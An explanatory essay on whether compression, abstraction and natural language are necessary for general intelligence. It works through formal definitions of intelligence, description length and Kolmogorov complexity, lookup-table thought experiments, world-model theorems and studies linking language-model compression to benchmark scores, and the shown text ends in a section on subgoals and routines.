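# Are abstraction, compression and language necessary for general intelligence?

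## What is said to be necessary, and for what?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well on a wide range of tasks, including ones the learner has not prepared for. People have it, some animals have it to some degree, and AI developers are trying to build machines that have it. According to one old view, general intelligence depends on compression and language. On this view, a mind compresses its experience into symbols, mainly words, and reasons by combining them. Critics point to infants, animals, people who lost their language after a stroke and, more recently, neural networks that compute with long lists of numbers.

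The view contains three claims. The first is that a generally intelligent system must compress what it knows, the second is that it must form abstractions, and the third is that it must have a natural language, meaning a human language such as English or a sign language. Any of these could be true without the others, and whether each is true depends partly on what counts as intelligence.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

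Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed many earlier definitions into one phrase: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made the phrase exact. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers those actions with new observations and a numerical reward. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of its success everywhere:

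$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

π is the agent, and μ ranges over E, the set of all environments whose behavior a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

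Legg and Hutter needed a weighting because there are infinitely many environments, and they defended this one by pointing to ordinary intelligence tests. Asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next. Test-setters mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. By Legg and Hutter's measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is a single complicated environment. It scores lower than a crude program that only records which action brought a reward after which observation. Nobody can calculate a real system's exact score, because K is not computable, and Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition that practical tests might approximate.

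Their definition measures how well an agent performs across environments and places no limits on its inner workings. They discuss the objection that a machine might pass a conversation test by looking up ready-made answers in an enormous table, and a proposal to exclude such machines by requiring a compressed representation of the subject. Their own definition has no such requirement. Nor do they assume that the agent understands language. It learns what to aim for from a reward signal, much as a dog does from treats.

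*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far new situations depart from that experience. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. Chollet argued against measuring intelligence by skill alone, because a developer with enough training data or built-in knowledge can reach any level of skill at a given task, and the resulting system may be useless at the next one. The definition therefore distinguishes the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. A finished chess program, for example, is a skill program produced by the intelligence of its programmers.

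Chollet also disagreed with Legg and Hutter about scope. They wanted one absolute scale for all possible agents, but Chollet held that we can only meaningfully assess intelligence over the range of human tasks. He concluded that a fair test should assume only the knowledge humans are born with, and should avoid language and even learned symbols such as arrows. The ARC-AGI puzzles are designed this way, and the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from very little experience. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) extends the definition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

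What is in dispute depends on which of the two definitions is used. Under Legg and Hutter's, an unlimited table of perfect answers would count as supremely intelligent, so the definition alone does not make compression necessary. The argument for compression has to rest on the limits of real systems, which have finite memory and have encountered only a small fraction of the situations they will face. Under Chollet's definition, the table does not count as intelligent, because filling it takes unlimited experience. Abstraction is then nearly necessary by definition, since a system that learns a general skill from three examples must have picked up something that those examples share with the new cases.

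Legg and Hutter's definition gives a language model full credit for whatever it can do after training on much of the internet, while Chollet's counts that training as experience and marks the model down for it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, and that Chollet's may be so tied to one class of puzzle that the test measures aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. A claim that something is necessary for general intelligence ought to hold under both kinds of definition or be explicitly limited to one.

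### One rule, stored four ways

Compression means representing data in fewer bits. It is lossless if the original can be recovered exactly and lossy if it cannot. The usual measure is description length, the number of bits needed to state a model together with the data that the model does not predict. An abstraction is a representation that keeps the structure several cases share and drops what differs between them. A symbol is a discrete, reusable token that stands for something and combines with others by rules. Words are symbols, and so are digits and chess notation.

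Abstraction, compression and language often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. A small example that distinguishes them is a list pairing each whole number from 1 to 1,000 with its square plus one: (1, 2), (2, 5), (3, 10), and so on up to (1000, 1000001).

The list takes 10,437 characters when written as a table, with a comma and a line break for each pair. Every answer is exact, but the table has no entry for 1,001.

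The formula n² + 1 takes a handful of characters, plus a note of the range. Together they reproduce the whole table, so the compression is lossless. The formula also covers 1,001 and every number after that, because it keeps what all the pairs have in common. It is written in symbols rather than English, but the English sentence "multiply the number by itself and add one" states the same rule in about forty characters.

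The fourth way is a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, change during training. A network with a hundred units of a common type between its input and its output has 301 adjustable numbers, which take up about 1,200 bytes, less than an eighth of the size of the table. A network of this type can only draw the curve as a chain of short straight segments. If the segments are evenly spaced and meet on the curve, the answers are off by up to 25 within the range, so the compression is lossy. Past 1,000 the last segment continues in a straight line, because the network has approximated the curve within the range without learning the rule. For the input 2,000 it gives about 2.99 million, while the rule gives 4,000,001.

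A network with a million weights would take up several hundred times as much space as the table. It might store each pair separately or have learned to compute squares, and an observer could not determine which from its size alone.

Compression is also possible without abstraction. An ordinary file compressor would cut the table by more than half just because the text uses only ten digits and two separators, but the smaller file would still have no entry for 1,001. Reading the whole table aloud in English ("one, two; two, five; three, ten") would use natural language without compression or abstraction. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) make a related point in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Someone who sees nine objects can reduce the sight to the word "nine", but the numeral "9", which is symbolic without being linguistic, works just as well.

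### What "necessary" can mean

Pencil and paper help with long multiplication, but they are neither necessary, since some people can do it in their heads, nor sufficient, since one also has to know the method. Fedorenko and colleagues similarly separate what is necessary from what is helpful in claims about language. The strong claim is that some kinds of thinking are impossible without words and sentence structure, and the weak claim is that language only makes thinking faster or more accurate. They add that proposals also differ in how much of thought they cover, in whether they emphasize language in general or features of a particular language, and in timing.

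The most confusion is about when something is needed. In *The cognitive functions of language*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers separates a "diachronic" role for language, in the development of a mind, from a "synchronic" one, in the thinking itself. In practice, nobody deprived of language would acquire the concepts of an electron or of DNA, which took scientists generations of joint work. Language is therefore needed to learn these concepts, but this does not show that a physicist needs words each time she thinks about electrons. Carruthers uses visual imagery as an example of something needed in the thinking itself. People asked to name the shape enclosed in a capital A plausibly have to picture the letter to find the triangle. The question is whether reasoning ever requires sentences in the same way.

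Much of the evidence is consistent with two different roles for language. Carruthers cites studies in which the children who talked to themselves most while working on a problem tended to be the most successful. Talking may help children acquire skills that they later use silently, or speech may be part of the machinery that controls thought. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, and it wouldn't show that speech is necessary in either case.

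A claim about what intelligence requires may apply only to human minds or to every possible mind. Carruthers argues that sentence structure has a role in combining different kinds of knowledge, but he presents this as a fact about how human minds happen to work, not a requirement for all minds. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) treats humans as the only available example of general intelligence, which makes it hard to distinguish what intelligence requires from what people merely happen to have. AI models now offer a second kind of example, though not a fully independent one, since the most general of them learned from text that humans wrote.

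With these distinctions in place, the claims come out as follows.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Compression is necessary | A generally intelligent system must hold what it has learned in fewer bits than the experience it learned from | A generally intelligent system whose knowledge has no description shorter than that experience |
| Abstraction is necessary | It must represent structure that different cases share | A system that handles unfamiliar cases well while storing and treating every case separately |
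| Natural language is needed for learning | It must learn from a natural language to become general | A generally intelligent person, animal or machine that never had a natural language or data made from one |
| Natural language is needed for use | It must use words or sentence structure whenever it reasons | A person who reasons well after losing language, or a machine that reasons well without forming sentences |

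One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity. Finding many intelligent systems that have language does not prove that intelligence requires it. A bird that grasps "same" and "different" without language would refute the claim that abstraction requires language, but not the claim that general intelligence does, unless the bird were also generally intelligent. Someone who thinks language is necessary can also narrow the claim from "all reasoning" to "some kinds of reasoning". Fedorenko and colleagues ask anyone who does this to say which kinds, and preferably which experiments would reveal them. They argue that if a kind of thinking requires language, it should always engage the brain's language system and should be impossible when that system is lost.

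### Two older hypotheses about symbols

The modern argument grew out of two proposals from the 1970s, which people sometimes take to be about language in the everyday sense.

The first came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. The lecture described a "physical symbol system", a machine that holds symbols, joins them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can designate an object, so that the system can use the expression to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. General-purpose computers fit this description closely.

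Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "necessary" to mean that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system could be organized to become generally intelligent. They presented the hypothesis as a broad empirical law that could turn out to be false, like the cell doctrine in biology. Their notion of a symbol "is not restricted to human symbol systems", so a machine that manipulated private codes no human could read would qualify.

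The other proposal is the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived in a 1975 book. It is primarily a claim about minds, that thinking works on structured mental symbols, often called Mentalese. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a thinker takes a mental sentence meaning that whales are mammals and another meaning that Moby Dick is a whale, and derives a third, which means that Moby Dick is a mammal. Mentalese has words and sentences in this sense, but surely no sounds. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, state that Mentalese is not a natural language such as Spanish or Haitian Creole, and that the hypothesis is compatible with reasoning in creatures that have no language.

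The main argument that thought has a language-like format is that anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. This is what one would expect if thoughts have parts that can swap places, as sentences do, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were an undivided whole. Much of the evidence for the pattern comes from introspection and what people say, so it is weaker for infants and animals. Rival formats for mental content include images, maps and lists of numbers. Maps and images represent space well but logic poorly, since the negation of a map is not a map. Many defenders of language-like thought, including Fodor, accept that a mind may use several formats. In *The best game in town* (2022), Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum argue that language-like formats keep turning up across the sciences of mind, while granting that there is no consensus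 about the format or formats of biological cognition.

Neither Fodor's hypothesis nor Newell and Simon's implies that thought is in English. A person who reasons well without words is evidence against the claim that natural language is needed to use general intelligence, but not against either hypothesis. A generally intelligent system with nothing in it that behaves like a symbol would be evidence against both hypotheses.

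### How a language model works

Language models are the obvious place to look for such a system, because their inputs and outputs are discrete symbols but they compute with lists of numbers in between. A language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces every token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model combines each token's list with the lists for earlier tokens, in proportions that depend on its weights. These internal lists are called hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

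The model computes new hidden states for each question, but its weights stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a neural network has no central processor and no memory locations in which to write symbols, only activity that spreads across weighted connections. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether the patterns in that activity nevertheless work as symbols.

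Training starts from weights that produce nonsense. The developers run the model over a huge body of text and compare its prediction at each point with the token that follows. The penalty is one bit if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave a quarter. An automatic procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Because the penalties are in bits, better prediction also means a shorter encoding of the text, which is why compression is part of the argument about these models. Afterwards developers usually train the model further, for instance on examples of good answers or by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems that a computer can check.

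A model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called chain of thought. Given the number 37 and the rule from the earlier example, it might write that 37 times 37 is 1,369, and that adding one makes 1,370. The steps help because the model passes through its layers only once per token, which limits how much it can work out before producing that token. It can then use the steps it has already written to work out later ones. The ARC Prize Foundation dates the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting to 2022, and credits OpenAI's o1 and o3 systems with first showing what models could do on its puzzles when they reasoned at length before answering.

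Language enters a model through its training text and through the words it writes while working on a problem. Researchers can remove the second without changing the first, either by forbidding intermediate text or by building models that carry out the intermediate steps in hidden states, which is called latent reasoning. If a model still solves the problem, it doesn't need to write words to do so, but it learned to solve such problems from an enormous amount of human language.

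## Must an intelligent system compress what it knows?

The case for compression starts from the fact that a system that predicts data better can encode it in fewer bits, whether the data is text or weather records. This shows only that intelligent systems could compress what they know. Whether they must is harder to settle and depends on how much memory they have.

### How a prediction becomes a code

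If a predictor gives an event the probability p, recording that the event happened takes −log₂ p bits, so likely events take fewer bits to record than unlikely ones.

A hypothetical weather record covers 1,000 days, 900 dry and 100 wet. Someone who knows nothing about the place gives each outcome a probability of 50%, and encoding the record with those probabilities takes 1,000 bits. A predictor that gives dry weather a probability of 90% needs 0.15 bits for each dry day and 3.32 for each wet one, a total of about 469. If wet days cluster, so that 60 of the 100 come straight after another wet day, a predictor can also use the previous day's weather. It gives rain a probability of 60% after a wet day and 4.4% after a dry one, which reduces the total to about 333 bits.

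Arithmetic coding turns these fractional code lengths into digits. The coder starts with the line from 0 to 1 and, using the second predictor, assigns the first nine-tenths to "dry" and the last tenth to "wet". If the first day is dry, it keeps the stretch from 0 to 0.9 and divides that in the same proportions. A wet second day narrows the stretch to 0.81–0.9, and a dry third day narrows it to 0.81–0.891. Every binary fraction that begins 0.1101 lies inside this stretch, so the digits 1101 identify the three days. The decoder divides the line using the same predictor and reads off the weather from where the number falls. Using four digits for three days saves nothing, because the wet day was unlikely. But likely sequences keep wide stretches, which take few digits to identify, and the code for the whole record comes within two bits of the 469.

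Turning a compressor into a good predictor is harder than the reverse. Delétang and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that language models make powerful compressors, also used a compressor to predict text. They treated a token as likely if adding it barely lengthened the compressed text. Predictors built from compressors have done much worse than language models.

In October 2026, Mazor, Morgan and Pass explained the difference with a theorem in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. They call a compressor monotone if sorting its codes puts the texts in alphabetical order. A predictor whose average loss is within δ bits of the theoretical minimum yields a monotone compressor within δ + 2 bits of it. Conversely, a monotone compressor within δ bits yields a predictor within δ bits. The ordering matters because all texts with the same opening words then have neighboring codes. A quick search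 finds where that group begins and ends, and its size gives the probability of the opening words. Comparing it with the smaller group that shares one more word gives the probability that this word comes next.

Without the ordering, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A good predictor still always gives a good compressor, but a good compressor may be useless for prediction. For example, each message might consist of a long scrambled string followed by the short key that generated it. A compressor can discard the string and keep only the key, but a predictor that reads from left to right reaches the string first and cannot guess it without breaking the cipher.

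### The shortest possible description

The number of bits needed to record the weather depended on who was predicting it. Kolmogorov complexity is meant to measure how compressible data are regardless of the predictor. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the data and stops, and Legg and Hutter's K is a quantity of this kind. The table of squares has a very low complexity for its size. Most data do not, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Of all the strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Compression works only on data with some regularity, and nobody could learn in a world without any.

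The measure depends on a reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator comes with it, so the lengths measured on two machines differ by at most the length of a translator, however long the data. That difference is negligible for a library of books, but it can dominate the result for a short string. For any given string, one can design a language in which a one-bit program produces it.

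Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could calculate it for any string. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Running every short program to see what it prints also fails, because some never stop and there is no general way to tell which. The search gives upper limits that may fall as it continues, with no sign that the latest one is final.

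In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on the same idea. His predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far, halves a program's weight for each bit of its length, and lets them all vote on what comes next. Suppose a computable random process μ actually generates the data, and that the shortest program for it is K(μ) bits long. Its vote then carries a weight of about 2 to the power −K(μ), so the combined predictor never pays more than about K(μ) bits beyond what the true probabilities would have cost, over the entire sequence. For a sequence of zeros and ones this leads to an error bound:

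$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

Solomonoff's predictor estimates the probability that the next digit in a sequence is 1, given the digits so far. If the process generating the sequence takes 1,000 bits to describe, the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones add up to at most 347 on average, even if the sequence never ends. The expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is then at most about 35,000. After that many errors, the predictor has in effect learned the process. However, the predictor is uncomputable, and the bound grows with the length of the process's description, which depends on the reference machine, so a badly chosen machine can make learning very slow.

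Solomonoff's result shows that a preference for short descriptions is enough for excellent prediction, given unlimited computing power. It doesn't show that every other method fails. The predictor also doesn't store its knowledge compactly, since it keeps every program that fits the data.

The practical version of these ideas is the principle of minimum description length, which *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) describes as choosing the explanation with the smallest description length, counting model and data together. In the weather example, suppose each probability takes five bits to state. The predictor with one probability needs 474 bits in total, and the one with two needs 343. A predictor with a separate probability for each of the 1,024 possible patterns of the last ten days would need over 5,000 bits just to state its probabilities, so its total would be larger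 even if it never made a mistake. Anyone can do this calculation after choosing a class of models and a code for describing them. The choice of code plays the same role as the choice of reference machine in the general theory.

Short descriptions also carry a guarantee about new cases. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of language models, describe one due to Zakerinia and colleagues. Let L be the number of bits needed to encode everything a learner has learned across several tasks, and N the total number of training examples. With 95% confidence, the learner's average error on new cases exceeds its error on the training cases by no more than

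$$\sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2N}}$$

With a million examples and a 10,000-bit encoding, the gap is at most six percentage points. With a two-million-bit encoding, the limit is 83 points, which guarantees very little. The formula does not include the number of weights, so a huge network can have a low limit if what it has learned has a short encoding. A learner with a long encoding may still do well on new cases, but the formula does not guarantee it. Classic learning theory also assumes that examples are independent draws from a single source, and Gan and colleagues note that web text is far from meeting this assumption.

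### A machine that stores every answer

If compression is necessary, a machine that compresses nothing should be unable to behave intelligently. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block discussed such a machine, which looks up ready-made answers in an enormous table. He argued that only a limited number of conversations of limited length are possible, so a large enough table could cover them all.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque argued in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* that a book of stored answers would be impossibly large even for a task much simpler than conversation, such as adding twenty ten-digit numbers. A person who can't add could find the sum in a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. They would use the first number to choose the chapter, the second to choose the section, and so on until they reached the answer.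 The book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque estimated that the universe has about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to hold about 10¹⁰⁰ entries. If the book held only 10²⁰ entries, which he put at the limit of what anyone could build, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen problem would be one in 10¹⁸⁰.

A second book in Levesque's example is the size of a pamphlet. It has a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for working through columns and carrying. Someone who memorizes it can solve all 10²⁰⁰ problems and, he argues, has learned to add.

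A third book falls between these two. It comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, 10²⁰ entries, and instructions for using it repeatedly to add the list of twenty numbers. Levesque counts this as real addition, carried out in base ten billion. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, one lookup would solve it, and he would not say that the user could add. So a system can rely on an enormous store of memorized cases and still do something general, as long as it breaks problems into parts and reuses what it has stored.

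The same reasoning applies to neural networks. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that networks have limited memory, so matching a situation to stored examples will fail wherever a fairly small pool of examples isn't enough to work out the right action.

A generally intelligent system with physical limits must compress, at least in the sense that it must use the same stored material for many situations, because it might face far more situations than it can store answers for. This is not true of every conceivable intelligence, since Block's machine is logically possible. Even Block's table, though stored in full, would probably have a short description, as Levesque's giant book does, because the pamphlet generates the whole book.

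The counting argument also doesn't show that a system must store what it has learned in fewer bits than its experience. It compares the system's memory with all the situations it might meet, which far outnumber those it has met. A weather forecaster could store every past day uncompressed and predict tomorrow's weather from the most similar days. Its memory would be as large as its experience, and it could still handle days unlike any it had seen. If its forecasts were good, they would give a short code for the coming year's weather, as in the earlier example. In that sense every good predictor compresses, even if it saves no storage space. Whether it must also shrink its records depends on how much storage it has and how quickly it has to search them.

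### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

The link between prediction and compression would matter less if an agent could act well without predicting anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that one broad class of agents cannot act well without a predictive model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had taken the opposite view in a well-known 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior can come from reacting to it directly.

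The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees which state it is in, and chooses its actions without randomness. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Two numbers describe the agent's competence. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals it can manage, and δ is its proportional shortfall from the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 reaches it at least 72% of the time.

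Richens and colleagues show how to work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot's forward step on a slippery floor works 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to find this out by watching the robot. The experimenter asks it to attempt the step 100 times, and lets it choose between two goals: that at most r of the attempts work, or that more than r do. The robot has to commit itself with its first action. When r is small, a competent robot bets on "more than r", and when r is large it bets on "at most r". It switches when r is near 70, and the switching point gives away the probability. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

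$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the slippery floor and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true probability at a depth of 101 and within 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. An agent that can pursue longer plans must therefore have more accurate information about its world. Its information about very rare events may still be poor, because the bound allows errors that are large relative to small probabilities.

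The researchers also tried the method on agents that break the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals at each depth tested. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues proved that its choices place no useful limit on the probabilities. They also state that the theorem establishes that the agent's behavior encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The conference version of the paper is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is closer to what they proved. Their theorem still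 establishes more than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite for the same conclusion. By Richens and colleagues' account, the 1970 theorem shows only that a certain kind of ideal controller acts without randomness, and a controller that does the same thing in every state would count as a "model".

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The result now covers agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. Without that condition, an agent could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin, achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and reveal nothing. The result also covers agents that can't see the true state of the world. The goals still refer to true states, though, so an agent may reach one without being able to tell. Its best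 plan is to choose one of the two goals on its first move and then act at random until that goal is reached. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it wouldn't need to know the hidden world. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for slowness.

Even in its extended form, the theorem sets a minimum on the information a capable agent contains but doesn't limit how much space that information takes up. A gigantic table listing the best action for every goal and every history would meet all the assumptions, and an experimenter could recover the probabilities from it just as well. The need for compression follows when Levesque's counting is added, because an agent that must carry an accurate model of a complicated world in limited room has to store it compactly.

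### Bits per character and test scores

Researchers can use language models to test whether better compressors are also more capable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured compression by the average number of bits each model needed to encode one character of text, using about 330 million characters from web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. They chose text more recent than the models' training data so that memorization would not affect the results. Within each of the three areas, average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

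The straight line may have been a feature of the models available at the time, which are now more than two years old. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models and at first found no clear correlation. Some models produced correct answers in the wrong format, and others had probably been trained on similar questions. Xuyang and colleagues then gave every model the same brief training in answer formats and tested them on more programming languages and kinds of task. This time, bits per character correlated strongly with the logarithm of the score (−0.956). They reported a typical error of 0.057 for this fit and 0.115 for a straight line, but the two errors may not be comparable, because one fit seems to be to the scores and the other to their logarithms. They suggest that the earlier study covered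 only one end of a curve, where it looks straight. The fit was worse for any single kind of task, and poor for the database language SQL.

Both studies leave out the size of the compressor. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, over 400 times as much as all the text that Huang and colleagues had it compress. They correctly argue that the model's size becomes negligible when it compresses enough text, but leaving it out means that they measured how well the models predict, not whether the models store what they know in fewer bits than the text they learned it from. A minimum-description-length calculation, which counts the model's size, would have ruled out every large model on the same test text.

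The correlation also doesn't show that compression causes ability. A developer with more computing power can train a larger model on more and better text, and that model will predict text better and score higher on tests. The two measures would then rise together even if neither affected the other. To test for causation, researchers would have to change how well a model compresses while holding its size, training data and computing budget fixed, and then see whether its abilities changed, rather than compare finished models from different companies.

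Some evidence suggests that better compression and greater ability do not always go together. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have been trained only to predict text. They note that later training on questions and answers stops a model from being a general-purpose compressor, yet developers do this training because it makes models more useful. Code length can also fall without any change to what the model has learned. Qin and Zhang gave language models outside help, such as a tool that reverses text or a set of rules that excludes illegal chess moves. These additions reduced the number of bits that the whole system needed.

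None of these results depends on what kind of code the system uses. Arithmetic coding turns even English text into a string of binary digits that nobody can read. Kolmogorov's definition works with any general-purpose programming language, and a neural network's weights are not sentences in any language. A reader of Levesque's pamphlet could slide one ruler along another instead of using its table of digit sums. Qin and Zhang applied the same measure to protein sequences, which are not a spoken language. A system might use words to compress what it knows, but the mathematics gives no reason to prefer words to other codes.

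## What does abstraction add to compression?

Johannes Kepler reduced about two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by abbreviating recurring terms. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) ask why Kepler's laws explain the motion of the planets and the stenographer's shortened records do not.

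Both versions are compressed, but only Kepler's is an abstraction of how planets move. His laws keep what all the orbits share, such as being ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and leave each orbit's size and shape to be filled in. They therefore apply to planets that Brahe never saw, about which the stenographer's book contains no information. For example, the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun, so a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth takes eight years to orbit it.

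### Is understanding the same as compression?

Many computer scientists and mathematicians have treated understanding and compression as the same thing. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann argue instead that someone understands a domain if they have a mental model of how its parts depend on one another, which lets them predict what will happen. They see compression as a by-product of understanding, its "representational shadow", because good predictions allow short descriptions.

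A program that makes zip files compresses text without understanding it, which is an obvious objection to any link between compression and understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program does exploit real regularities, since some strings repeat and some symbols are more common than others, but that these are in the text and not in its subject. The stenographer's shorthand is similar. It would work on other books that use the same terms, but it is useless for working out where Venus will be next week. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that all compression reflects a grasp of some structure, and that one always has to ask which structure.

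Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, defends the stronger claim that understanding is compression. By his definition, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. His main example comes from teaching logic. Students who have just crammed for an exam may have memorized a proof of 20 or 30 steps that he never has. He can rebuild the proof from a few basic facts and rules, while a student who forgets one step may be lost. A commentator suggested that what matters in such cases is useful knowledge, whether or not it is compressed. Wilkenfeld answered that understanding means applying what one has to new cases, so the ratio of what a person can produce to what they have stored is important.

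The stenographer is a problem for this view. Wilkenfeld considers a similar case, in which a person learns a quick rule for one run of symbols in a proof and memorizes the rest. He agrees that the rule adds no understanding, but he explains this by saying that people rarely find such tricks useful and that understanding is something we care about in people. His answer therefore depends on a fact about human memory. By his definition, someone with an unusual memory who stored Brahe's catalog in shorthand would understand the planets slightly better than someone who stored it in full. Wilkenfeld also accepts an awkward consequence for curve fitting. If a person wants to understand 22 measurements and nothing else, a complicated curve that follows them closely gives more understanding than a simple curve with a list of errors. The simple curve is better only for someone who also wants to know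 about future measurements.

Queloz and Beckmann handle these cases better because they tie understanding to prediction in the domain itself. But their formula, a version of description length, does not by itself distinguish Kepler from the stenographer. Shorthand will shorten next year's entries as well as last year's, since the same terms will recur. The formula distinguishes the two only if the data are the planets' positions rather than the text that reports them. Shorthand doesn't help predict where Venus will be tomorrow, so it saves no bits in encoding that position, while Kepler's laws save nearly all of them. Wilkenfeld could make the same change by counting only information about the planets and requiring new cases. The two sides would then agree about most examples and differ mainly over whether "understanding" refers to the model or to its compactness.

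The ability to handle unfamiliar cases matters more for general intelligence than whether we call it abstraction. Compression helps with unfamiliar cases only to the extent that it captures structure they share with familiar ones. Queloz and Beckmann add that a person doesn't have to be able to state this structure. They count a chess grandmaster's sense of a position as a mental model, even if the grandmaster can't put it into words.

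### Subgoals and routines

A compact rule saves storage. Layers of abstraction can also save work, which matters to any system with limited time.

Suppose a problem takes 12 steps to solve, with 10 options at each step. There are 10¹² possible sequences, and a computer that tests a million a second needs about eleven and a half days to try them all. If the solver knows which points a solution passes through after four and eight steps, it can search for a way to the first point, then from there to the second, then to the goal. Each stretch has 10⁴ possible sequences, so there are 3 × 10⁴ in total, which the same computer can test in 0.03 seconds. The solution is still 12 steps long, but the search is faster because the solver can confirm each stretch before starting the next, so the possibilities add up instead of multiplying.

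If no solution passes through one of the subgoals, the solver will fail however long it searches. But it can still do some guessing. With 100 candidates for each subgoal, there are 10,000 pairs, and trying every pair takes at most 300 million sequences, less than a three-thousandth of the full search. In everyday planning, subgoals are usually abstractions. "Get to the airport" covers every route and means of transport, and a traveler can decide on it before choosing how to get there.

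Programmers gain something similar by naming a routine. If a program uses a routine of 20 instructions 50 times, writing it out each time takes 1,000 instructions. Defining it once and calling it 50 times takes about 70. Routines can also call other routines. If the lowest of four routines has ten basic instructions, and each of the others makes ten calls to the one below it, the four definitions contain 40 instructions and the top routine carries out 10,000. Most routines also accept inputs, so one definition covers cases that differ in detail, whereas an ordinary file compressor matches exact repeats.

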